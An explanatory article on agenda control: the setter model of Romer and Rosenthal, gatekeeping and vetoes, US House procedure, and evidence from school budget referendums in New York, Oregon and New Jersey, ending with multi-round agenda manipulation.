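# Gatekeeping and proposal monopoly: how much power lies in deciding what a committee or legislature votes on

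## Proposing, blocking and the fallback

Agenda control is the power to decide what a committee, a legislature or an electorate votes on. It differs from the power to vote, and different people often hold the two. For example, a board may write a budget that residents can only accept or refuse, or a committee may hold back a bill that most of the chamber would pass. Economists and political scientists have studied agenda control for decades, mainly in local referendums and the US Congress, and they disagree about how much it matters.

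In a simple case from New York State, the school board of Lyndonville, a district of 620 students, asked residents on May 19, 2026 to approve spending of $19,194,000 and a tax increase of 2.5 percent. Residents rejected the budget, 172 to 129. The board put the same budget to them again on June 16, and they rejected it again, 327 to 292. Rivers (2026) reported in *Lyndonville's school budget voted down second time, forcing contingency budget* that a former board member, Bill Jurinich, had told the board the week before that it should have made some cuts instead of bringing back the same figure. He could not put a smaller budget on the ballot himself.

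Under New York education law, the school board prepares the budget (New York State Senate, *Vote on school district budgets*). Residents may submit separate propositions, but they vote on the budget as the board wrote it. If they reject it, the board may resubmit it once, with or without revisions, or skip the second vote. If no budget passes, the board must adopt a contingency budget, which may not raise more in tax than the district levied the year before (New York State Senate, *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget*, 2019). In Lyndonville, this meant no tax increase and $266,495 in cuts.

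The *fallback* is whatever holds if nothing passes. The literature also calls it the status quo or the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, gave the field its standard model of a vote like Lyndonville's. They call the person or group that alone may propose an alternative to the fallback the *setter*, and note that the law generally fixes the fallback, so the setter cannot choose it. The fallback can be much harsher than New York's. In Oregon, when they wrote, a district's fallback grew by roughly 6 percent a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916. Many districts had a base so low that they went to the voters every year with a fallback of zero.

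Defeats like Lyndonville's are rare. NYSSBA's *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026), a preliminary count by the state's school boards association, gives 633 approvals and 28 defeats for the May vote; NYSUT's *School Finance* (2026), from the state teachers' union, gives 645 and 29. These counts don't show whether residents got the budgets they wanted, because a board would pass nearly everything whether it proposed what most people like or asked for slightly less than the most they would tolerate.

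### The line and the median member

Telling those two boards apart requires a way to describe how far a proposal lies from what the voters want. The usual method is to place every possible tax increase on a line, from zero upward, and mark each voter's *ideal point*, the outcome that voter likes best. Preferences are *single-peaked* if a voter likes options less the further they lie from the ideal point in either direction. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal 1990) draws this as a curve over the possible budgets, with the ideal point at the top. A voter with such preferences who wants 3 percent prefers 4 to 6 and 2 to 1. Single-peakedness alone does not determine whether she prefers 2 or 5, since these lie on opposite sides of her ideal point.

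A committee of five, A to E, is voting on a tax increase, and its members' ideal increases are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 8 percent. C is the *median member*, since two members want a smaller increase and two want a larger one. The fallback is no increase. Any member may propose, and each votes for the option closer to their ideal. E proposes 5 percent, B counters with 2, and D then proposes 3.

| Vote | A (0) | B (1) | C (3) | D (4) | E (8) | Outcome |
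|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against the fallback of 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 wins, 3–2 |
| 2 against 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 wins, 3–2 |
| 3 against 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 wins, 3–2 |

The process stops at 3 because no other figure can beat it. A, B and C have ideal points of 3 or lower, so they prefer 3 to any higher figure. C, D and E have ideal points of 3 or higher, so they prefer 3 to any lower figure. The proof requires only that preferences are single-peaked. It doesn't depend on how far apart the ideal points are, so if E wanted 80 percent instead of 8, the committee would still settle on 3.

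The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. Black assumed, according to Vlek's lecture slides *Duncan Black*, that the committee sets each motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that gets a majority against them all. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the result does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension, such as a budget that settles both the tax rate and the split between teaching and sports. It can also fail in a single dimension if preferences have two peaks. Romer and Rosenthal expect single-peaked preferences over school spending where families have few private or parochial schools to turn to. Where such schools are available, a parent who would pay for one unless the public school were very good may like a high budget best, a low one next, and a middling one least. Single-peakedness is sufficient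 but not necessary for a majority winner, and *Top Monotonicity* (2011) points to many settings in which one exists without it.

The assumption that matters most for agenda control is that anyone may propose. If only E may propose and the committee votes once, the table ends after its first row and the tax rises by 5 percent. C would rather have 3, but nobody offers it, and 5 is closer to 3 than 0 is. Romer and Rosenthal make the same observation about referendums, where the median voter cannot simply hold out for a better proposal if no rival proposals appear. How far E could push beyond 5 depends on the fallback, and their model gives the exact limit. Predicting the outcome still requires more than the members' positions. Rosenthal also includes the setter's own preferences, the rules of procedure, whether voters look ahead or take each vote as it comes, and what everybody knows about everybody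 else.

A second New York district shows how little a take-it-or-leave-it vote reveals. The board in Randolph first asked for a budget that would have raised the property tax levy by 39.75 percent. Residents refused it in May, 313 to 191. The board cut the increase to 19.75 percent, and in June they refused that too, 602 to 491, as The Post-Journal's *Randolph voters defeat budget in revote* (2026) records. If people judge by distance on the line, a majority that prefers no increase to 19.75 percent has a median ideal point somewhere below 9.9 percent. Would 5 percent have passed? The board never proposed it, and the law allowed no third vote. (The inference is rough in any case. Twice as many people voted in June as in May, and a contingency budget also limits what the money may buy, so it is not quite a point on the tax line.)

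### Proposing, gatekeeping and vetoing

People often use "blocking power" or "control of the agenda" to cover three powers that lead to different outcomes, even when the same person holds them all. The committee of five can be used to separate them.

Under a *proposal monopoly*, only E may propose. This let E move the tax from a fallback of 0 to 5 percent, well above what the median member wanted. Under *gatekeeping*, anyone may propose and amend, but E decides whether the subject comes up at all. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, defines this power as a unilateral right to enforce the status quo. It does not help E when the fallback is 0. The tax stays at 0 if E keeps the gate shut and rises to 3 percent, the median member's choice, if E opens it. E prefers 3 percent to 0, so E opens the gate.

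Gatekeeping power is useful to a member who prefers the fallback to what the committee would choose. Suppose an earlier decision has fixed an increase of 10 percent, which will take effect unless the committee acts. All five members want a lower increase, but E, the gatekeeper, wants 8 percent and knows that the committee would choose 3 if it could vote. E therefore blocks a vote, and the 10 percent increase takes effect.

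A *veto* lets E reject what the others have passed. With the same fallback of 10 percent, the others know that E would reject 3, but they can pass 6.5. E accepts 6.5 because it is nearer to E's ideal than 10 is, and all five members are better off than they were with the gate shut. E could not have reached this bargain as a gatekeeper, because E would have had no further say after opening the gate and the majority would have had no reason to stop at 6.5. Crombez and colleagues prove more generally that making someone a gatekeeper does worse than giving the same person a veto, judged by whether anyone can gain without someone else losing.

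In practice the powers overlap. A setter who is free to propose nothing is also a gatekeeper, because making no proposal leaves the fallback in place. The New York boards have only part of this freedom. They must bring a budget to the May vote, but if it is defeated they may go straight to the contingency budget. Residents can veto the budget, but their only way to shape it is to vote no and hope that the board revises it.

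How close a bill's sponsors come to a proposal monopoly depends on the amendment procedure. Members may amend the proposal under an *open rule*, but may only accept or reject it under a *closed rule*. If E's bill for 5 percent comes up under an open rule, against a fallback of 0, someone moves to change 5 to 3 and wins. Under a closed rule, members must choose between 5 and 0, as in Lyndonville. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) adds an intermediate form, the structured rule, which allows only amendments listed in advance.

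### A bill's path through the US House

The House of Representatives divides these powers among many people. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker, who presides over the chamber, refers it to the committee that deals with its subject. The committee's chair can stop the bill by doing nothing. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a text and vote on it. A majority of the committee can also stop a bill after markup by declining to report it to the House. The Congressional Research Service explains that this seldom happens because committees rarely mark up a bill unless they expect a majority to support it.

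A reported bill goes onto a calendar, and many never leave it. Majority party leaders generally decide which bills the House takes up. For most of these they use a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, so a little over a third can defeat the bill. For most others they go to the Rules Committee, which writes an open, structured or closed rule for each bill, setting how long the House will debate it and which amendments, if any, members may offer.

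The Rules Committee can stop a bill by writing no rule for it. The majority party holds nine of its 13 seats, and the committee normally does what the party's leaders want, but a faction can capture it. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes how this happened in the Congress of 2023–24. In the bargaining that made him Speaker, Kevin McCarthy gave three of the Republican seats to the hard-line Freedom Caucus and an ally. The committee's four Democrats typically voted against the majority's proposals, so when the three joined them, their seven votes were enough to keep a bill from the floor. McCarthy's successor, Mike Johnson, got around them by passing contested bills under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote.

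If the committee does produce a rule, it goes to the *floor*, the full membership of the chamber when it debates and votes. Members vote on the special rule before they reach the bill, and a simple majority can reject it. The House therefore votes under a closed rule only after most of those voting have agreed to it. Members then debate the bill and vote on whatever amendments the rule permits. The minority party may move to send the bill back to committee, a motion that needs a majority to pass. The final vote is on passage, where a majority can defeat the bill.

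The Senate must pass the same text. Ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can hold a bill up. The President may veto the bill, and Congress rarely musters the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Through the Rules Committee stage, opponents stop a bill by gatekeeping, which prevents a House vote unless 218 members sign a discharge petition to force the bill out of committee. From the final House vote on, they mostly stop it by rejecting what others have proposed.

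Scholars disagree about who holds the real power. One view, which grew out of Romer and Rosenthal's model, is that power lies with whoever writes the proposal and depends on how bad the outcome would be if it failed. Another is that the standing committees hold it, because they can bury a bill when they expect the floor to rewrite it in a way they dislike. A third is that the committees serve the majority party, whose leaders keep measures that most of their members oppose off the floor. The fourth is that the floor majority holds the power, because it tolerates all these gatekeepers and could remove them, as the House showed when it curbed the Rules Committee or changed its membership in 1910, 1949 and 1961.

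## A monopoly proposer gains from a bad fallback

The argument that power lies with whoever writes the proposal starts with a simple example. Suppose the median voter in a town wants a school budget of 100. Only the school board may propose a budget, residents vote on it once, and the budget is 60 if they reject it. The median voter will accept anything up to 140, because 140 is as close to 100 as 60 is. A board that wants as much money as possible therefore proposes 140 and gets it. If the fallback were 0, the board could get 200.

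Romer and Rosenthal worked out the general case in 1978. They assume that everyone votes, that only one vote is held, and that the setter knows what every voter wants and seeks the largest budget the voters will pass. They have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe in the service and may also enjoy running a bigger agency. An elected board might be more moderate, since its members have to face the voters again, but Romer and Rosenthal think it just as plausible that winning a seat takes so much time and money that only people with a strong interest in schools will run.

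### How far the setter can go

Call the fallback q, the median voter's ideal point m and the proposal x, and suppose that x is higher than q. The formula is simplest if preferences are symmetric, meaning that a voter minds a budget 20 too high exactly as much as one 20 too low. Each voter then picks whichever option is closer, so everyone whose ideal point lies above the midpoint between q and x votes yes. Half the electorate has an ideal point at or above m, so the proposal passes as long as the midpoint is no higher than m:

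(q + x) / 2 ≤ m, which is the same as x ≤ 2m − q.

In Romer, Rosenthal and Munley's *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1987), a budget-maximising board proposes this limit, 2m − q. A setter whose ideal point s is lower than the limit proposes s instead. When q is below m and s is above m, the outcome is therefore the smaller of s and 2m − q. The table gives outcomes for m = 100, including two cases in which the fallback is above m.

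| Fallback | Outcome if the setter wants the largest budget | Outcome if the setter's ideal is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 130 |
| 60 | 140 | 130 |
| 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 150 | 150 | 130 |

As long as the fallback is below 100, a budget maximiser gains one unit of budget for every unit the fallback drops. The setter who wants 130 gains from a lower fallback only until the fallback reaches 70, because at that point 130 already passes.

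The median voter never ends up worse off than under the fallback, because the setter can't pass an increase without that vote. But a budget maximiser takes the whole gain from moving away from the fallback and leaves the median voter no better off, since 60 and 140 are equally far from 100. The more moderate setter leaves the median voter some of the gain. With a fallback of 0, the median voter ends up 30 away from the ideal budget instead of 100. Other voters can end up worse off than under the fallback. A resident who wants a budget of 70 would much rather keep 60 than pay for 140, but is outvoted.

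When the fallback is above m, the setter can't use it to push the budget higher. If the fallback is 120, more than half the voters want less than that, so they would reject any increase. A budget maximiser prefers 120 to any cut, so it leaves the budget there. Most residents would vote for 100, but only the setter can propose it, so the setter acts as a gatekeeper and 120 stands. If the fallback is 150, the setter who wants 130 and the median voter both gain from a cut, so the setter proposes 130 and it passes.

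The exact numbers depend on symmetry, but Romer and Rosenthal prove without assuming it that lowering the fallback never lowers the budget that passes, provided preferences are single-peaked and the fallback is below m. A voter who prefers 140 to a fallback of 60 must have an ideal point above 60, since otherwise she would like 140 less than 60. She therefore likes 40 even less than 60, and would also vote for 140 against 40. Lowering the fallback never loses the setter a vote, so any budget that passed before still passes.

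The deciding voter need not be the one in the middle. Romer and Rosenthal show this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Building a new bridge means demolishing the old one, so the fallback is a working bridge of a given quality rather than a lower level of spending. In their example with three voters, the approved spending falls as the quality of the old bridge rises, and each voter is decisive at some level of that quality. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets a new one costing more than any of the three would choose. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one, as long as the new bridge was worth building.

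### Why voters may want a tax they can't refuse

Suppose a town is choosing between two rules for its school board. Under the strict rule, the board must ask the voters for every dollar. Under the loose rule, it may levy 60 on its own authority and must ask for anything above that. The strict rule's fallback of 0 lets a budget-maximising board get a budget of 200, while the same board gets 140 under the loose rule. Everyone whose ideal budget is below 170 is therefore better off with the loose rule, even though the strict rule appears to protect taxpayers better.

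Romer and Rosenthal call this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". It arises because no tax also means no schools, and the board can use that prospect to win approval for a large budget. If the board could levy 100 without a vote, the median voter would get exactly the budget they want. If it could levy 130, it would levy the full amount, which is more than the median voter wants but still better for them than 140 or 200. The paradox depends on the board wanting a larger budget than the voters do, since a board that wanted 100 would propose 100 under either rule.

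Romer and Rosenthal drew a warning for Congress from this, though they said it went beyond their formal model. A 1976 Senate bill, meant to eliminate outdated programs, would have required federal programs to justify themselves from a base of zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal thought the bill might instead strengthen agencies whose work a majority couldn't bear to lose, especially if committees had too many reviews to examine each one closely. They argued that a fallback above zero would better limit spending on those programs.

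Another remedy is to end the monopoly by letting citizens put their own measures on the ballot, as some places do through the voter initiative. Matsusaka and McCarty, in *Political Resource Allocation*, note that earlier researchers expected this competition to bring policy closer to what the median voter wants. In their model, the effect depends on how far officials' aims differ from voters' and how uncertain voters' preferences are.

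If rival proposals competed freely, the outcome would be m whatever the fallback was. Under a monopoly proposer, places with worse fallbacks should have bigger budgets, other things being equal, so comparing budgets across places with different fallbacks is a way to test for monopoly power.

### A setter who has to guess

No superintendent knows the limit exactly, because voters' preferences and turnout are uncertain. Suppose a board thinks the median voter's ideal budget is equally likely to be 90 or 110. If the fallback is 60, a budget of 120 is sure to pass, while 160 passes half the time and otherwise leaves 60, for an average of 110. The board asks for 120. If the fallback is 80, the safe request is only 100. A request for 140 passes half the time and otherwise leaves 80, which again averages 110, so the board gambles on 140.

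A better fallback has therefore raised the request, even though the average outcome has fallen from 120 to 110. It has also created a risk of defeat, which doesn't exist in the model with full knowledge. Tests of the model that use what boards ask for, rather than what they end up with, need to account for this.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to random turnout and to several elections in a row. If the setter may try again after a defeat and voters take each vote as it comes, the best plan is to start high and come down. A lucky turnout may pass the first request, and a defeat costs little while another attempt remains. (Voters who foresee the next proposal may hold out for it, which changes the problem.)

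### Oregon's school closures

Oregon in the 1970s was a nearly ideal place to test this. The fallbacks were based on spending in 1916, so they differed widely for reasons that no current school board controlled, and many were too low to run the schools at all. Boards could hold several elections in a year, but some districts used them all without passing a budget and closed their schools for months, so voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously.

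Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how much each district would propose based on its residents' incomes, what a dollar of school spending cost them in tax, and the number of students per family. They then added the fallback to the analysis. They didn't observe the point at which schools would have to close, so they estimated it from the data, at about $211 per student. The average district proposed to spend $957.

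Districts whose fallback was just below the $211 line proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent based on its standard error, but the effect has the sign that the setter model predicts. If the fallback did not affect the outcome, there would be no jump at the line.

Above the closure line, the results fit less well. If setters knew their voters perfectly, proposals should fall as the fallback rises, but they rose by a little under 2 percent for a fallback 10 percent higher. The authors had not predicted a direction, because with random turnout the effect can go either way, as it does for the board that gambles on 140. The districts may also have differed in ways that income and tax cost don't capture. A district that spent heavily on schools in 1916, and so had a high fallback in 1971, may still have cared more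 about them. If so, the comparison at the closure line probably understates the effect of the threat, since the districts that cared less about schools proposed more spending. The unmeasured differences could also run the other way, and a comparison of districts in a single year can't rule that out.

A second piece of Oregon evidence comes from districts whose fallback was so high that the board held no vote, as was usually the case in Portland. Romer and colleagues report that these districts, as a group, spent over 99 percent of what the law let them spend without a vote. A budget maximiser with a fallback above m would do the same. If these boards had been trying to give the median voter the right budget, a fair number would probably have left some of their authority unused, unless the 1916 formula happened to match what residents wanted half a century later.

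The votes were also fairly close. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The average first vote corresponded to 53.5 percent in favour. A setter who wanted the largest possible budget and knew what voters would accept would request an amount that barely passed. An average near 50 percent, with results spread widely on either side, therefore suggests that setters tried to get as much as they could but misjudged the voters. On Ladha and colleagues' estimates, overshooting by $50 per student would turn a typical 53.5 percent in favour into a defeat with 44.6 percent.

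Of the 42 boards that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut the budget by more than 2 percent. Lyndonville's second attempt fit this pattern. Ladha and colleagues estimated how far boards corrected their mistakes, on a scale from 0, where a board ignores the result, to 1, where it adjusts completely. Their estimate was 0.22, with an equally large standard error, so there is no clear evidence that boards learned. Learning can't be ruled out either, since only 42 districts held a second vote and 17 a third.

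Resubmitting the same request may have been sensible. Ladha and colleagues cite a survey by Rubinfeld of a Michigan district where a budget failed and then passed unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. A defeat may alarm the residents who would lose most from a closure, and a board that expects them to vote next time has less reason to cut. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell between elections even though turnout rose, which may mean that some residents changed their minds as the closure came nearer. This fits poorly with the standard version of the model, which assumes fixed preferences and random turnout. It suggests that a board can gain more from a bad fallback by letting voters see it getting closer.

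### Voters who don't see the state's money

Oregon also gave each district a lump sum of state aid, averaging $229 per student. A voter who knew about the aid would want lower local taxes, since part of the bill was already paid. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked 97 percent of it. A board could therefore get approval for the local budget that residents would have wanted without any aid, and then spend the aid on top. This raised proposed spending by about 30 percent, twice the effect of the closure threat.

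The two effects also reinforced each other. State aid counted towards the fallback, so voters who overlooked it overestimated how bad a defeat would be. If voters had been fully informed, nearly every district in the sample would have been above the closure line.

This part of the evidence is less secure than the rest because it infers what voters knew from what districts spent, without asking them. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, which is close to the opposite of the earlier result. They agreed with the earlier work, however, that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied danger of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. Romer and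 colleagues, using New York data, generally found no sign that aid raised spending beyond its effect on residents' incomes, though some of their estimates were inconclusive.

Even so, the Oregon result points to a gap in the original model, which assumes that voters know both options exactly. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, considers the case where only the setter knows what will happen if the proposal fails, so voters must look for clues in the proposal itself. A superintendent who asks for a lot may know that the alternative is dire, or may be hoping that residents will think so.

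*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) reverses this, with ballot measures in mind. Its voters know the fallback but not what the proposal contains or what the setter wants. A setter who knows that voters can't tell a moderate proposal from an extreme one gains no votes by being moderate. The setter therefore proposes whatever suits the setter best, and the voters choose between that and the fallback. Neither need be close to what most of them want, and they may pick the one they would have rejected with better information.

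Voters in Lupia's model can protect themselves without studying the measure. A trusted source can help by telling them whether the proposal lies above or below the fallback. Seeing that the setter paid to put the measure on the ballot also helps, because nobody would pay for a change too small to be worth the cost. Such cues also restrain what the setter proposes in the first place, but only if the choice of proposal affects the cue.

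### Oregon raises the fallback

Districts with low fallbacks may also differ from others in other ways, so the best test is to change the fallback within the same districts. Oregon did this in 1987. Until 1990, a "safety net" gave every district a fallback of at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the model again and found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening a bad fallback.

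This is stronger evidence than the comparison from 1971, because a district's history or its residents' long-standing attitudes to schools can't explain a change that came with the new law. Other things may have changed across Oregon in the same years, but the result is what the model implies. In the simple model, however, the safety net wouldn't bring budgets back to what the median voter wants. A board that had passed 140 one year would have a fallback of 140 the next. It couldn't get more, but nobody could make it propose less. Only inflation would reduce the budget's real value, since the law protected only the dollar amount. At 5 percent inflation, a fallback of 140 would be worth about 133 after a year.

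### New York's milder threat

New York's school boards have never had a fallback as bad for voters as Oregon's. In the 1970s, as now, the fallback was a contingency budget that covered teachers' salaries and other ordinary expenses, though the district might have to give up extras such as school sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76, and 142 of them lost the first vote.

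They couldn't run the Oregon test because they didn't know most of the fallbacks. Nobody had calculated the contingency budget for districts that passed their regular budgets. They did find that districts on contingency budgets spent about as much as the others. The setter model can produce this result too, so it doesn't show that the votes made no difference. If m is 100, a board with a fallback of 110 can pass nothing higher and spends 110. A board with a fallback of 90 wins a vote for 110 and spends the same amount.

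The share of yes votes was more informative.

| Students in district | Districts | Average yes, first vote | Lost first vote | Average yes, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 | 48.1% |

Small districts usually passed their budgets comfortably, while votes in large districts were close to evenly split. Suppose m is 100 and the fallback is 60. A board that tries to give the median voter what she wants proposes 100 and gets the votes of everyone whose ideal is 80 or more. A budget maximiser proposes 140 and gets about half the votes. This pattern suggests that boards in large districts were behaving more like budget maximisers than boards in small ones.

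Another explanation is that voters in large districts may differ more in what they want. In a village where nearly everyone wants between 80 and 120, a proposal of 100 gets almost every vote. In a large, mixed district where 45 percent want less than 80, the same proposal gets only 55 percent, even though the board has done nothing aggressive. Romer and colleagues had no direct measure of how divided the residents were, but when they let the number of students affect both spending and votes, they concluded that district size mainly reflected differences among voters. After allowing for income and tax cost, a district with 10,000 students spent about 10 percent more per student than one with 1,000, but some of that difference could come from the cost of running a large district.

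The second votes are harder to explain unless boards were pushing for more than the median voter wanted. A board that had aimed for the median voter and misjudged should have been able to propose something widely popular the second time. But support in the second votes averaged close to 50 percent in districts of every size, and a district's first result only weakly predicted its second (the correlation was 0.21). Romer and colleagues infer that the boards that lost the first vote were the ones playing "hardball". That seems right for many of them, but districts that lose a vote are also more likely to be divided, and in a divided district even a reasonable second proposal may not win by much.

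They also used their estimates to predict what would happen if a budget needed more than a simple majority to pass. Requiring 60 percent would have cut average spending per student by about 5 percent, and requiring two-thirds by about 9 percent. Spending would hardly have changed in the village that passed its budget with 94 percent. In the most affected district, a large one where the budget had failed with 45 percent in favour, the cuts would have been 17 and 28 percent. They present these results as preliminary, since voters and boards might behave differently under a new rule.

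New York later carried out a more direct experiment when it introduced budget votes in its small city districts in 1998. In the setter model, a board that needs no vote spends s, and a board that needs one spends the smaller of s and 2m − q, so a vote should reduce spending wherever the board had been spending more than a majority would accept. *Fiscal effects of budget referendums* (2012) compares the small city districts with similar districts and finds that the small cities did cut spending. The board still decided how to divide the total that residents voted on. The paper finds that the districts spent less on teaching and had more students per teacher, but kept up their spending on administration.

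### When refusing costs little

New Jersey used a different fallback. If residents rejected a school budget, it went to the town's governing body, which decided what to cut. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the cuts were usually not deep. The fallback was therefore a slightly smaller version of the board's proposal, so the board couldn't use it to pressure residents into voting yes. Residents who wanted lower taxes had good reason to vote no.

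Rejecting a budget lowered property taxes that year in New Jersey. Barr and Dee (2016), in *Property Taxes and Politicians*, examined more than 3,600 budget elections there and compared districts where the budget narrowly passed with districts where it narrowly failed. A few votes either way are close to chance, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. This method deals with hidden differences better than the Oregon study of 1971 could, but it measures the effect of losing a vote, not the effect of the threat.

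The simple model predicts that New Jersey's boards would lose often, but most of their budgets passed, in elections where fewer than one in five registered voters took part. In 2010 Governor Chris Christie campaigned for a no vote, turnout rose above 25 percent, and nearly 60 percent of communities rejected their budgets. A model in which everybody votes can't explain that swing. Boards had apparently been relying less on a bad fallback than on most of the budget's opponents staying at home.

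Lawmakers then allowed districts to move their school elections to November and drop the budget vote, and capped the growth of property taxes at 2 percent a year. Boards could now levy a tax up to the cap without asking voters, much as in Romer and Rosenthal's paradox. New York has had a cap since 2012 but kept its votes. In a year when almost 98 percent of budgets passed there, the Empire Center, a think tank in the state, counted 309 districts, nearly half the total, that proposed the highest levy the cap allowed. It took this as a sign that the cap had stopped boards from spending more. But some of the other boards chose to override the cap, and the rest asked for less than it allowed, either because they feared the voters or because they didn't want the money.

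## A proposer who can keep proposing may get nearly everything

A school board that makes one request on one issue can get no more than the median voter will accept. When a decision covers several issues, such as a tax rate, a building plan and teachers' pay, there may be no median voter. Majorities may then prefer plan B to plan A, C to B, and A to C, and a proposer who can make more than one proposal can use such cycles to move the outcome toward what it wants.

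*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four policies, W, X, Y and Z. Suppose a chair makes all the proposals but has no vote, and three council members, Ana, Ben and Cal, decide by majority.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | W | X | Y | Z |
| Ana | Z | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Z | W |
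| Cal | Y | Z | W | X |

The fallback is Z, the chair's worst outcome. Any proposal that passes becomes the new fallback, and the chair may then propose again. If the members consider only the two options in each vote, the chair starts with Y, which beats Z with the votes of Ben and Cal. She then proposes X, which beats Y with the votes of Ana and Ben, and finally W, which beats X with the votes of Ana and Cal. The council ends up with W, the chair's favourite, although all three members prefer the original policy, Z.

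Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that such circles are normal once a choice has two or more dimensions. For almost any arrangement of ideal points, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. A setter who chooses the order of proposals can therefore lead short-sighted voters to any policy.

### Voters who look ahead

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied in 1984 that experienced legislators foresee how a series of votes will end. In their model, the setter fixes the order of proposals in advance. Suppose the chair announces that she will propose X first and Y second. If X passes, it will beat Y, and if X fails, Y will beat Z, so the first vote is in effect a choice between X and Y. Ana and Ben choose X.

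The chair can't do better than X under these rules. With far-sighted voters and a fixed order, a setter can only get a policy that beats the fallback, Z, or one that beats a policy that beats Z. X qualifies because it beats Y, which beats Z. W doesn't qualify because it beats only X, which loses to Z.

Ali and colleagues drop the fixed order and let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. She gains flexibility but can no longer bind herself to a plan, so it isn't obvious whether she is better off. In the example, she gets W again if there are three rounds. The table gives the outcome for each fallback and each number of rounds remaining.

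| Fallback | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| Z | Y | X | W |

We can solve the problem by starting from the last round, when the chair proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the fallback. A fallback of Z therefore leads to Y, Y to X, and X to W.

Now suppose two rounds remain and the fallback is Z. If the members reject Y, they will get Y in the last round anyway. If they accept it, they will move from Y to X in the last round. Ana and Ben prefer X to Y, so they vote for Y now and the council ends up with X.

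If the council rejects Y with three rounds left, it has two rounds starting from Z, which lead to X. If it accepts Y, the remaining two rounds start from Y and lead to W. Ana and Cal prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, even though Ana likes Y least, because she knows the council won't stay at Y. Ana and Cal then pass the other two proposals as well. The proposals are the same as with short-sighted voters, but the members now pass them because they foresee the outcome.

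All three members would do better if they agreed to refuse every proposal and keep Z. But Ben and Cal prefer Y to Z, so they would break the agreement in the last round. If they could make it binding, the chair would get nothing. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken the setter. This matters for any real legislature, because parties exist partly to hold such agreements together.

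The chair may not need the intermediate steps. Ali and colleagues show that in some equilibria she proposes W immediately and it passes, because the members expect that if they reject it, they will end up with W anyway or with a policy that a majority likes less. An outsider would see a single vote for a policy that every member ranks below the fallback, and might wrongly conclude that the members wanted it.

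### When the setter gets her favourite

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that she and a majority strictly prefer to it. The example meets this condition because the chair and a majority prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X.

Suppose there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. Then, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite from every possible fallback if and only if the problem is manipulable. One fewer round than the number of policies is always enough. When policies vary continuously, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes if there are enough rounds and voters break ties consistently.

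If the condition fails, there is at least one fallback from which the chair can't reach her favourite, however many rounds she has. Suppose X beat both her favourite, W, and the fallback, Z. Starting from Z, she would propose X in the last round and get it. Members would know this, so no majority would accept an earlier proposal that led to W, since most would prefer X.

In such a case, the members may not believe the chair's threats. Suppose also that W beats Y. The chair could then get W by proposing it first and threatening to propose Y if it failed. But if W did fail, she would rather propose X than Y, so the members would reject W and wait for X. She would do better if the order of proposals were fixed in advance than if she could change it after each vote, because the members would then believe the threat.

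A single issue usually fails the test. The board that could raise a budget from 60 to 140 in one vote would gain nothing from a second, because a majority would refuse to go any higher. When a policy lies between the setter's ideal and the median member's, no change can benefit both the setter and a majority. New York's school boards therefore don't get a dictator's power from their second vote, at least while everybody knows what the voters want.

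Other procedures could remove even the setter's advantage on a single issue. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes one that uses a single round of voting to select the option that would beat every other, in a simple setting where everyone knows the members' ideal points. The procedure is less useful when majority preferences form a cycle, because then no option beats all the others.

### Adding issues and side payments

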